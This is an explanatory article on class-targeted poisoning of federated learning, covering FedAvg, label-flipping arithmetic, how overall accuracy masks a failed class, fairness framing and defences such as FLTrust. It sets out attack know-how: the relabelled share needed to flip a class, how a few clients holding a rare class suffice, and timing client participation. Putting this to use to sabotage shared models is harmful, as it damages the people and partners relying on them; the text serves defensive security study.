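# Class-targeted poisoning in federated learning and the unfairness it causes

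## How one class can fail while overall accuracy stays high

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones, hospitals or companies, train one shared machine learning model while each keeps its own data. Each participant trains the model on its own examples and sends only the result to a central computer, which combines the results into the next version. Because nobody else sees the examples, a dishonest participant can carry out an attack called poisoning, either by training on false examples or by sending a result that no honest training would produce.

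Class-targeted poisoning is an attack on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes such as kinds of road sign, types of e-mail or diagnoses. The attacker wants the shared model to fail on one class, or on all but a few. The model's overall accuracy, the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly, may then barely change or may collapse, depending mostly on how much of the data the failing classes make up.

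### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) set out the standard procedure for federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the photos people take and the text they type on their phones, which are useful for training but often too private to collect. They called the participants clients and the coordinating computer the server. The server holds the global model, which is the shared model that the clients train. A round runs as follows.

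1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the global model.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data. It goes through its examples in small batches, often several times over, and after each batch shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Each client sends the retrained parameters back. The examples stay where they are.
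4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

Written out, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total over the clients taking part. The rule goes by the name FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, write it in terms of updates, an update being the change that a client makes to the global model:

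$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\bigr)$$

The two forms agree because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to 1. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and one parameter of the global model is 2.0. After local training, the clients send back 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The new value is 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5, or 1.8. The smallest client moved the parameter furthest, by a full unit, but only a tenth of that movement reaches the average. The server averages a dishonest client's update in the same way, but it relies on the client's own report for both the update and the number of examples behind it.

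McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks produces a useful model. They trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated learning provides this common starting point by sending every client the same global model at the start of a round.

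The mix of classes usually differs from one client to the next, and so does the amount of data. One person's photos are not representative of everybody's, and some people use their phones far more than others. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) gives the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases. The survey also distinguishes two scales of system. In cross-device learning, the clients are many devices, such as phones, each with little data; Google's keyboard is the usual example. In cross-silo learning, the clients are a limited number of organisations or data centres, each with a great deal of data.

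The server has little to check, since it never sees a label. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging does not require knowing which client sent which update, so clients could send updates anonymously. This would help privacy but make an attacker harder to trace. They mention clients that send corrupted updates, but put the problem outside the scope of their paper.

### Kinds of poisoning

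An attacker can take over genuine clients or register fake ones. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical attacker who uses one powerful computer to simulate many smartphones.

The malicious client can then poison either its data or its update. In data poisoning, it changes its training examples or their labels, then trains as prescribed. In model poisoning, it tampers with the update itself. Cao and colleagues observe that a model poisoner can do anything a data poisoner can, since a client can always train on false data and submit the result as its tampered update. The reverse is not true. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that model poisoning is stronger because the update need not correspond to any ordinary training. Averaging also weakens data poisoning more than model poisoning. *From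 Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how client data affect training, cites measurements suggesting that aggregation can dilute wrongly labelled examples until they have little effect.

An untargeted attack lowers accuracy in general, while a targeted attack makes the model wrong only on inputs the attacker chooses. If those inputs all carry a special mark, or trigger, the attack is called a backdoor. In an example from Cao and colleagues, malicious clients relabel cars with certain stripes as birds, and the finished model then classifies any car with those stripes as a bird.

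NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that untargeted attacks usually reduce performance so much that they are visible in ordinary metrics. In federated learning, they also tend to require control of a large percentage of the clients.

An attack on a class does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is targeted, because the attacker chooses which class should fail, but it affects every ordinary member of that class and needs no trigger. NIST describes targeted poisoning as changing the prediction on a small number of samples, whereas a class can be a tenth of the data. Unlike a backdoor, which does not change predictions on clean inputs, a class attack shows up on a normal test set if someone checks the results for each class.

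Sun and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that assigns members of a source class to a target class the attacker picks, and classifies everything else correctly. They add a looser variant, which they call semi-targeted, in which the attacker cares only about the source class and can use whichever target class works best.

### Who would attack a single class

Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to avoid being recognised. A spammer wants the mail filter to classify their messages as anything except spam, such as sports or politics. A person on a blacklist wants a face-recognition system to identify them as anyone who is not on it. Sun and colleagues also mention a driverless car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign or a billboard, though it is harder to see what the attacker gains in that case beyond the harm itself.

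Competition is another possible motive. Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, consider drug companies that use federated learning on their private data to train a shared model of how pairs of molecules interact. One company might attack the training so that the model does badly on its competitors' drugs. In *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, Rance and Svoboda (2023) describe a company that wants the shared model to do well on a drug it owns and badly on others. They concede that a company which only wanted good predictions for its own drug could train a model alone, more cheaply. The attacker gains indirectly, through what its competitors lose. Discovery could also break up the collaboration, so the attack makes most sense for a company that expects to remain unidentified or no longer needs its partners.

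A client may also harm some classes without intending to. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions selfish clients that partly replace the global model so that it favors their own kind of data, which may worsen its performance on other classes.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists documented cases. In several large campaigns around 2016, attackers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail to try to retrain Google's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Others submitted many slightly different samples from one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, to get that family misclassified. Both attacks targeted a single class for the reason that Sun and colleagues give. These cases show that attackers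 have real motives for such attacks, but neither system was federated. NIST lists no real incidents in federated systems, and the evidence about those systems comes from laboratories.

### From the confusion matrix to overall accuracy

A confusion matrix shows how such an attack affects accuracy by counting which classes the model confuses. It has one column for each true class and one row for each class the model can predict. The matrix below is for an invented mail filter tested on 1,000 messages.

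| | truly personal | truly newsletter | truly spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| classified as personal | 580 | 15 | 45 |
| classified as newsletter | 18 | 333 | 3 |
| classified as spam | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 580 + 333 + 2 = 915, so the filter is 91.5 percent accurate. But it lets through 48 of the 50 spam messages.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, defines class recall as the fraction of a class's true members that the model classifies correctly. In the confusion matrix, this is the class's diagonal entry divided by its column sum, which is the number of inputs that truly belong to the class. Recall is 580/600 (about 96.7 percent) for personal mail, 333/350 (about 95.1 percent) for newsletters, and 2/50 (4 percent) for spam.

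Overall accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number $N$ of all inputs. Write $c_i$ for the correct answers in class $i$ and $N_i$ for the number of its true members. Multiplying and dividing each term by $N_i$ gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{N} = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\cdot\frac{c_i}{N_i} = \sum_i p_i\, r_i$$

where $p_i$ is the class share, the fraction of all inputs that belong to class $i$, and $r_i$ is its recall. Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, with each class counting in proportion to its size. For the mail filter this comes to 0.60 × 0.967 + 0.35 × 0.951 + 0.05 × 0.04, which is 0.915 again. Spam contributes a fifth of a percentage point. Had the filter caught 48 of the 50 spam messages instead of 2, its accuracy would have been 96.1 percent, so the near-total loss of the class costs 4.6 points.

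If a class goes from recall $r$ to zero and nothing else changes, accuracy falls by exactly $p \times r$. For a model that was nearly perfect beforehand:

- with ten classes of equal size, losing one costs 10 points
- with a hundred classes of equal size, losing one costs 1 point
- if the class makes up 0.5 percent of the data, losing it costs 0.5 points, however many other classes there are

Real models make mistakes even before an attack, so losing a whole class usually lowers their overall accuracy by less than it would for a perfect model. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports results by class for an ordinary model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures divided equally into ten classes of animals and vehicles. With no attacker involved, the model recognised 91.4 percent of automobiles and 62.5 percent of cats, and its average over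 the ten classes works out at 77.9 percent. An attack that made it misclassify every automobile would lower that average by 9.1 points, while doing the same to cats would lower it by only about 6.3, because the model was already getting more than a third of them wrong.

A 10-point drop in overall accuracy is hard to miss, but a 1-point drop may not cause concern. In Rance and Svoboda's 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy without any attack was 92.70 percent under plain averaging and 91.59 percent under Krum, an aggregation rule meant to limit the effect of dishonest clients. That 1.11-point difference is larger than the drop that would result from completely losing one class in a hundred.

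The formula also gives a lower bound on the recall of each class. If accuracy is $A$, the errors make up a fraction $1-A$ of all inputs, and in the worst case they all fall in the same class. The recall of a class with share $p$ is therefore at least $1-(1-A)/p$, which guarantees nothing when it is zero or negative. A model with 95 percent accuracy correctly classifies at least three quarters of any class that makes up a fifth of the data, but it may misclassify every member of a class that makes up a twentieth or less.

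Gains in other classes can also hide a loss, because overall accuracy is a weighted sum. The shares in the formula are those of the test set, which is what Opitz means by calling accuracy "strictly tied to the class prevalences in a specific data set". A hospital that tests a model on equal numbers of ten diseases will see a 10-point drop in accuracy if the model stops recognizing one of them. If one patient in 200 has that disease, the same failure lowers accuracy among the hospital's actual patients by half a point.

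### Three outcomes that look alike in words

Accounts of these attacks often describe the resulting model as "biased towards" some class. This phrase can refer to at least three different outcomes, for which the formula gives very different accuracies.

In one case, the model classifies the source class as the target class and everything else as before, which is what the spammer wants. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which two fake clients made a digit classifier label 96.2 percent of handwritten 1s as 7s. With ten digits of roughly equal frequency, this lowers overall accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. The model still labels real 7s correctly, so the target class keeps its recall, but about half of the digits it labels as 7s are now really 1s.

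Some attacks keep a few favoured classes accurate while all the rest fail. Overall accuracy then can't exceed the favoured classes' share of the test data plus the little accuracy that survives in the other classes. Rance and Svoboda (2023) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with three clients, one of them malicious, and started the attack after 80 clean rounds. The attack left two favoured classes at 93.35 percent accuracy and the other eight at 0.34 percent on average. Weighting these figures by the classes' shares gives 0.2 × 93.35 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 18.94 percent, which matches the overall accuracy they report. A comparable model trained without the attack reached 91.03 percent, so overall accuracy alone is enough to show that something is wrong with the attacked model.

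The extreme outcome is one-class prediction, in which the model assigns every input to the same class. Recall is 100 percent for that class and zero for every other, so accuracy equals that class's share of the data. With ten equally common classes, accuracy is 10 percent, no better than guessing. But if 99 percent of card payments are legitimate, a model that labels every payment legitimate is 99 percent accurate and detects no fraud. The same is true of a network intrusion detector that labels all traffic harmless when 99 percent of it is.

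The table compares the three for a model that made no errors before the attack. The prediction share of a class is the fraction of all inputs that the model assigns to that class.

| Outcome | Accuracy, ten equal classes | Accuracy, failing classes 1% of the data | Largest prediction share, ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class read as target class | 90% | 99% | 20% |
| Two favoured classes, the rest fail | 20% | 99% | depends on where the errors go |
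| One-class prediction | 10% | 99% | 100% |

When classes are equal in size, a model that fails on one class and a model that predicts one class for every input have very different accuracies. When the failing classes are rare, the two accuracies can be identical, and only per-class recall and the share of predictions given to each class distinguish the models. A model that always gives the same answer can score above 90 percent only if more than 90 percent of the test inputs belong to one class. A report of both high accuracy and one-class prediction on a balanced test set of ten digits must therefore contain a mistake or combine figures from different data.

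A completely successful attack on the source class differs from one-class prediction only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, a fraud detector that labels every fraud as legitimate, and still labels legitimate payments correctly, gives the same answer for every input. This probably explains some of the loose language, because spam, fraud and intrusion detection are often two-class problems with a rare class that somebody would like to hide.

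Accuracy can also be misleading when client data is uneven. Suppose a client tests the global model on its own examples, 95 percent of which belong to one class. A model that always predicts that class will be 95 percent accurate on this client's data but 10 percent accurate on data balanced across ten classes.

The formula also works for groups of people, with group shares and group accuracies in place of class shares and recalls. In their 2025 paper, Rance and Svoboda also attacked a model trained on US census records, aiming to lower its accuracy on records of women. The gap in accuracy between the favoured records and the others widened by 53.44 points, but overall accuracy fell only from 84.81 to 81.57 percent. If accuracy on the favoured records stayed constant, the harmed records made up about 6 percent of the data. If the harmed share was larger, accuracy on the favoured records must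 have risen and offset part of the loss.

### Whether unequal recall is unfair

Rance and Svoboda call their attack an attack on fairness. They consider a model fair if its accuracy is even across subpopulations of the data, and they count both the image classes of CIFAR-10 and the women in the census records as subpopulations. This usage is fairly common in machine learning. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) already applied the word to differences in accuracy between classes. *On the Impact of Data Quality on Image Classification Fairness* (2023) justifies the usage on the grounds that, in image recognition, the protected variable (the trait that should not affect how well the system works) is often what the model predicts.

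By this standard, the ordinary model that recognised 91.4 percent of automobiles and 62.5 percent of cats was unfair to cats. This sounds odd because a class of objects is not a group of people, and a picture of a cat has no right to be classified correctly.

The usual definitions of fairness support this objection. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) uses a standard one, equality of opportunity, which compares the recall of the same class between groups of people. For instance, it compares how often a model detects a disease in women who have it and in men who have it. A model that misses the disease in everyone passes this test because its recall is zero for both groups. Applying such definitions also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) points out that the input to an image-recognition system usually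 doesn't contain this information.

Philosophical accounts of discrimination also require a person who is harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry starts from a generic definition, under which something discriminates against a victim if it disadvantages the victim because of some trait. On an unrestricted view, any trait counts, even an astrological sign. The entry describes standard accounts as requiring a socially salient group, such as a race, religion or gender, that shapes how people deal with each other in important settings. Even the unrestricted view requires a victim, and an image class made up of cat pictures does not include one.

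The objection is right that unequal recall is not unfair in itself, and equal recall is not always desirable. A system that reads road signs should arguably miss fewer stop signs than parking signs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* allows for this kind of priority, and reports that giving one class a hundred times the normal weight in training raised accuracy on that class from 83.7 to 97.0 percent.

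But the objection applies only to classes where errors harm no particular people. Sometimes the members of a class are people, as when the classes are diagnoses or faces, and low recall for the class means a high error rate for those people. In other cases, particular people depend on the members of the class. The compounds in the shared drug model have no interests, but the companies that own them do. It is doubtful that such a company is a victim of discrimination, because owning a certain molecule is not a socially salient trait. It can still complain of unfairness in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes comparative complaints, that one person or group fares worse than another, from non-comparative ones, that someone fares worse than they ought to, for example because the algorithm is inaccurate. Some scholars would call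 the non-comparative kind a matter of justice instead of fairness. Under either name, a company that contributed data to a shared model has such a complaint if a partner deliberately made the model less accurate for its compounds, however well the model works for anyone else.

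## Relabelling one class: how label flipping works

In label flipping, a client that wants the shared model to misclassify one class relabels its real examples of that source class as the target class, then follows the server's training procedure. In a shared mail filter, for example, it might relabel all its spam as newsletters without changing the messages. The client needs no knowledge of the model and does not tamper with the training software, so someone without expertise can carry out the attack.

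### From a false label to the global model

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes ends in an output layer with one output per class. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, $h$. The output for class $c$ combines these numbers into a score, using its own weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

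$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the class $y$ on the label:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient shows how the loss changes when a score changes. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ for the labelled class and nothing for the others, and the derivative of the logarithm is $p_c$. So

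$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, give the same expression for the parameters of the output layer: the gradient for $b_c$ is this number, and the gradient for $w_c$ is this number times $h$. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each example raises the score of the class on its label and lowers all the other scores.

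For example, a model that recognises sketches might be 70 percent sure that a drawing shows a circle. The table shows the direction and relative size of the change one training step makes to each score, depending on the drawing's label.

| | circle | donut | all other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| push from the true label, "circle" | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
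| push from the false label, "donut" | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |

Honest and dishonest clients push the circle and donut outputs in opposite directions. They push the remaining outputs in the same direction and by the same amount, so most of the damage stays within those two classes.

A false label also changes the circle score more than a true one does, and the difference grows as the model improves. Once the model assigns a 98 percent probability to "circle", a true label raises the circle score by 0.02 units while a false label lowers it by 0.98, so one false label cancels 49 true ones. This advantage shrinks as the attack takes effect, because true labels raise the score more as the circle's probability falls.

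The server then averages the updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis show that if each client takes a single gradient step, FedAvg's weighted average equals one step on all the clients' pooled examples, so the global model changes as if it had trained on one large data set with some wrong labels. Clients normally take many steps per round, which makes the equivalence approximate.

### The tipping point at one half

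The pooled view makes it possible to work out how many false labels the attacker needs. Let $s$ be the relabelled share, the fraction of all source-class training examples, across all clients, that carry the false label. Suppose the relabelled examples look just like the honest ones, so that nothing in a drawing of a circle tells the model whether its label is "circle" or "donut". Averaged over the source class, the gradient for the target class's score is

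$$(1-s)\,p_T + s\,(p_T - 1) = p_T - s$$

and the same calculation for the source class gives $p_S - (1-s)$. Training stops changing the scores when both are zero, which means $p_T = s$ and $p_S = 1-s$. The best-fitting model gives the target class a probability equal to the relabelled share. The model that was 98 percent sure of a circle, for instance, is in balance with one false label in 50.

The model predicts whichever class has the higher probability, so its prediction changes once more than half of the source class is relabelled. With 49 percent of circles relabelled, the model still predicts "circle" every time, though with low confidence, while with 51 percent it always predicts "donut". An attacker who divided the false labels equally between two target classes would need to relabel more than two thirds of the source class, because each target would receive only half of $s$.

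The attacker needs to flip a majority of the labels in one class, which can be a small part of all the data. If circles make up a tenth of the drawings, flipping just over 5 percent of all labels is enough. The same reasoning extends beyond classifiers to models that generate an image of whatever class the user requests, and *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) derives a formula for the effect of flipped labels on these models.

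### Losses below the tipping point

In practice, source-class recall starts to fall well before half the labels are false. One reason is that some inputs are borderline. Suppose an honestly trained model would give an input probability $q$ of belonging to the source class and the rest to the target class. Relabelling a random share $s$ of the source class lowers this to $(1-s)q$, and the prediction changes if the result is below one half, that is, if

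$$q < \frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

With 10 percent of the class relabelled, the model misclassifies inputs that it would otherwise have classified correctly with less than 55.6 percent confidence. This confidence threshold rises to 62.5 percent with 20 percent relabelled, 83.3 percent with 40 percent relabelled, and 100 percent with half relabelled, so the model then misclassifies even the clearest examples.

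Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found losses of this kind in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, the first systematic study of label flipping in federated learning. They divided each of two image sets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes), evenly and at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds. Between 2 and 50 percent of the clients were dishonest and relabelled all their examples of the source class. Because the data were divided evenly, roughly the same percentage of all source-class examples was relabelled. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the source class lost, averaged over ten runs.

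| Dishonest clients | Dogs relabelled as cats | Shirts relabelled as T-shirts | Trousers relabelled as dresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

Borderline examples explain part of the pattern. Without an attack, the model mistook 200 dogs for cats and 118 shirts for T-shirts, but only 18 pairs of trousers for dresses. Dogs and shirts lost recall gradually as the share of dishonest clients grew, while trousers were almost unaffected up to 20 percent and then fell abruptly. But borderline examples don't explain every pair. The model mistook only 16 airplanes for birds, yet airplanes lost 10.2 points when 10 percent of clients were dishonest, more than dogs did. Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that existing confusion between two classes is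 a poor guide to which attack will work best. Sun and colleagues later approached this problem by measuring the distance between classes.

Chance in the selection of clients also matters, because the effect in each round depends on the relabelled share among the five selected clients, which varies a great deal. If 10 of the 50 clients are dishonest, they hold a majority of the five places in about 5 percent of rounds. This rises to about 15 percent with 15 dishonest clients and 31 percent with 20. Even when half the clients are dishonest, honest clients are in the majority in half the rounds, which may be why recall for trousers fell by 42 points at that level rather than to zero.

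Recall for the dog class was zero once 40 percent of the clients were dishonest, which neither borderline examples nor chance fully explains. The likely reason is that each client trained on all its data before reporting back. When the model is accurate, a false label changes it more than a true one does, so two dishonest clients can outweigh three honest ones within a single round, before the honest labels can counteract the change.

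When the model stopped recognising any dogs, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent. Dogs are a tenth of the test pictures, so those errors alone should have lowered it by 6.9 points. Gains in other classes must have added back about 3 points of overall accuracy, and most of that probably came from cats. Detailed figures for runs with 10 percent dishonest clients support this. Dogs lost 6.1 points of recall, cats gained 3.0, and the other eight classes together changed by 0.17, so overall accuracy would have fallen by about 0.3 points. In all six pairs of classes that Tolpegin and colleagues tried, the target class gained between 0.25 and 3 points of recall, and the combined change in the remaining classes was never more than 0.34. The target class gains because false labels raise its score, so the model assigns more doubtful pictures to it, whether they really show cats or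 dogs.

### Who takes part in the last round

Tolpegin and colleagues also varied when the dishonest clients took part. When these clients participated only before round 75, scores on the source class recovered quickly after they left, because the remaining clients had true labels. The final model was usually as good as one that had never been attacked, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to get there.

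When the attack began at round 75, recall of the source class fluctuated from round to round, depending on how many dishonest clients the server picked. Recall could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round included three or four more of them than the previous round, and rise by as much when it included three or four fewer.

The damage in the finished model therefore depended heavily on the final round. Final recall for dogs was 57.5 percent when at least one dishonest client took part in that round and 73.1 percent when none did. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5 and 89.6 percent. On average, having a dishonest client in the final round lowered the source class's recall by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. With five dishonest clients among 50, at least one takes part in the final round about 42 percent of the time. Multiplying that by the 15.6-point difference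 for dogs gives 6.6 points, close to the average loss of 6.1. So more than half of the finished models had little or no damage, and the rest had about two and a half times the average.

An attacker can get its clients picked more often by making them available when honest ones are not. Google's keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and on wifi. In the experiments, when dishonest clients made up at least a tenth of the total and the server picked them more often than honest ones in the later rounds, they could lower performance on the source class by over 20 points.

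### A few clients can hold most of a rare class

With even data, an attacker who wants half the examples of a class needs about half the clients. With uneven data, the two numbers can be very different. If client $k$ holds $m_k$ examples of the source class, and the dishonest clients relabel all of theirs, the relabelled share is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{dishonest}} m_k}{\sum_{\text{all } k} m_k}$$

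Clients that have no examples of the class don't affect the share of its examples that are relabelled. Suppose five clients hold equal numbers of examples of a rare class, and three of them are dishonest and relabel all of theirs. The relabelled share is 60 percent, however many other clients there are. In a federation of 5,000 clients, the attacker would control only 0.06 percent of them.

The other 4,995 clients can't correct the false labels either, because only examples labelled with the source class raise that class's score, and all other examples lower it slightly. These clients help only by teaching the model what the other classes look like.

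*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related attack that relabels unusual examples from the tail of the data. The attack works best when the attacker holds most of these examples, and honest updates erase its effect when honest clients hold more of them. Because hospitals specialise in different diseases, one hospital may treat most patients with a rare disease. That hospital could carry out the attack alone, and a systematic error in its records could have the same effect unintentionally.

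In October 2026, Perifanis and Pavlidis tested the effect of uneven data as part of a summer school on federated learning. They used simple drawings in ten classes from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game, and began with a model that already classified 97.5 percent of them correctly. Ten clients then trained its output layer for 50 rounds, all taking part in every round. For each experiment, the researchers picked dishonest clients at random, and these clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The ten clients held 1,381 training circles in total, but some had many and others few.

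The attack success rate in the table is the fraction of test circles that the finished model labelled as donuts. In the FLTrust defence, the server keeps a small set of clean examples, here 1,000 drawings, and trains on them each round to produce a reference update. The server gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the reference update, and scales all updates to the same size.

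| Dishonest clients | Circles relabelled | Success rate, FedAvg | Success rate, FLTrust | Overall accuracy, FedAvg | Overall accuracy, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 97.62% | 97.66% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 97.64% | 97.64% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 96.48% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 97.68% | 97.66% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 87.92% | 88.02% |

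Three dishonest clients who held nearly two thirds of the circles did more damage than five who held only about a fifth of them. The five held half of all the training data, but their success rate stayed at 0.6 percent, the rate at which the model mistakes circles for donuts without any attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that success follows the relabelled share of the source class, not the fraction of dishonest clients. They ran each configuration only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results fall in the order the pooled calculation predicts.

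The effect was smaller than the share of false labels would suggest. With 64.3 percent of circles relabelled, the best-fitting model should call a typical circle a donut, yet the attack changed the model's answer on only one test circle in eight. Slow training is part of the reason, since the model started out accurate and the success rate was still rising at the end, but it rose only from 11.8 to 12.6 percent in the last ten rounds. The larger reason is probably that the relabelled circles did not look like the test circles, so the false labels mostly taught the model to call strange circles donuts. The researchers had given the clients drawings that the original model found difficult, while the test circles were ordinary ones, and 403 of the 500 had been in the original model's training set.

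FLTrust stopped the attack by three clients without excluding any of them. It reduced their combined weight from 34.3 to 19.0 percent and limited the size of their updates. The test conditions were favourable because the server's clean drawings came from the same source as the test drawings. When all ten clients relabelled their circles, FLTrust only delayed the attack, whose success rate passed 80 percent in round 9 instead of round 7. The server uses its clean drawings to score the clients but does not include them in the average, so they can't replace true labels that no client supplies.

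### Newer attacks with the same aim

Two more recent attacks go beyond changing labels. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to make factory inspection models mistake one type of defect or material for another while classifying the rest correctly. With 8 of 20 clients dishonest, it succeeded on 83.97 percent of source-class images, averaged over three data sets. The success rates of three earlier attacks, including the one by Tolpegin and colleagues, were 15.57 to 30.8 points lower. (The abstract mistakenly gives 83.97 percent as the improvement over earlier attacks.) Overall accuracy averaged 85.13 percent, almost 9 points lower than without an attack. Most of this drop comes from the misclassified source-class images. In a data set with six equal classes, an 84 percent success rate limits overall accuracy to 86 percent even if the model makes no other mistakes.

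Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, attacked a model that sorts electrical signals into one normal class and four kinds of disturbance, aiming to make it mistake one kind of disturbance for another. The server used an aggregation rule that discards the largest and smallest models it receives. In a federation of ten nodes, one dishonest node had no effect, but two or three were enough for the attack to work. By the end of the most successful runs, the model misclassified every example of the source class. Averaged over the attack, accuracy on the other classes stayed above 99 percent, and overall accuracy was between about 85 and 90 percent. The attacker also controlled how its nodes trained, so the study doesn't test the effect of the relabelled share alone, but it suggests that a small minority of nodes can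 be enough in a small federation.

### How many dishonest clients are realistic

Most of these experiments assume that an attacker controls between a tenth and half of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that no real attacker could do this. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at around $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones, or build such a network and keep it hidden. Anyone able to do that could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app could reach that many phones, but would probably also control the server and so have no need to poison anything. The paper estimates, from surveys and discussions with practitioners, that at most 0.1 percent of clients would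 send poisoned data and at most 0.01 percent would tamper with their updates.

At these levels, attacks had little effect in their experiments. Poisoned data from 0.1 percent of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, even with plain averaging. One reason is that the server picks only a few clients at a time. If it picks 50 per round and one client in a thousand is dishonest, about 95 percent of rounds include no dishonest client. The experiments on timing suggest that the model largely recovers between the rounds that do include one.

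Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. An attack on one class should be measured by the share of that class's examples that are relabelled, not by the number of dishonest clients. They estimate that a dishonest client could train on up to 100 times as much data as the average client. Suppose 0.1 percent of clients did so, using only relabelled examples of a class that makes up 1 percent of everyone else's data. About 91 percent of the examples of that class would then be relabelled. If the server limited every client to the average amount of data, the share would be about 9 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend such a limit against untargeted attacks, and this calculation gives a further reason for it. Their objection is convincing for common classes and large numbers of phones, but weaker for classes that few people have.

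It is weaker still for federations of institutions, which Shejwalkar and colleagues say have between 2 and 100 members. Even in a federation of 100, one dishonest member is 1 percent, so an upper limit of 0.1 percent would mean that no member is ever dishonest. They come close to assuming this. They argue that banks and hospitals are bound by contracts, risk prosecution, and employ professionals to maintain their software, so an outsider would find it hard to break in and stay in. They therefore tested only bad data from the institutions' customers or patients, spread over institutions that each serve the same number of people, and found that it had no effect. This result doesn't show what a dishonest bank or hospital could do.

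Contracts are a weak deterrent to label flipping, which is hard to prove when nobody else can see the data. Rance and Svoboda's drug companies would have a commercial motive for it. An attacker only has to change the labels once, before training starts, so the attack doesn't require a lasting break-in. *BRFID* (2026) models such a case in a simulated network of three clients that train a shared intrusion detector. One client, which could represent an insider or a compromised supplier, labels all attack traffic as harmless. It supplies only a third of the model's 300 decision trees. But at least 60 percent of each type of attack traffic goes to a single client, so for the types that go mainly to the dishonest client, most of the examples in the federation carry the false label.

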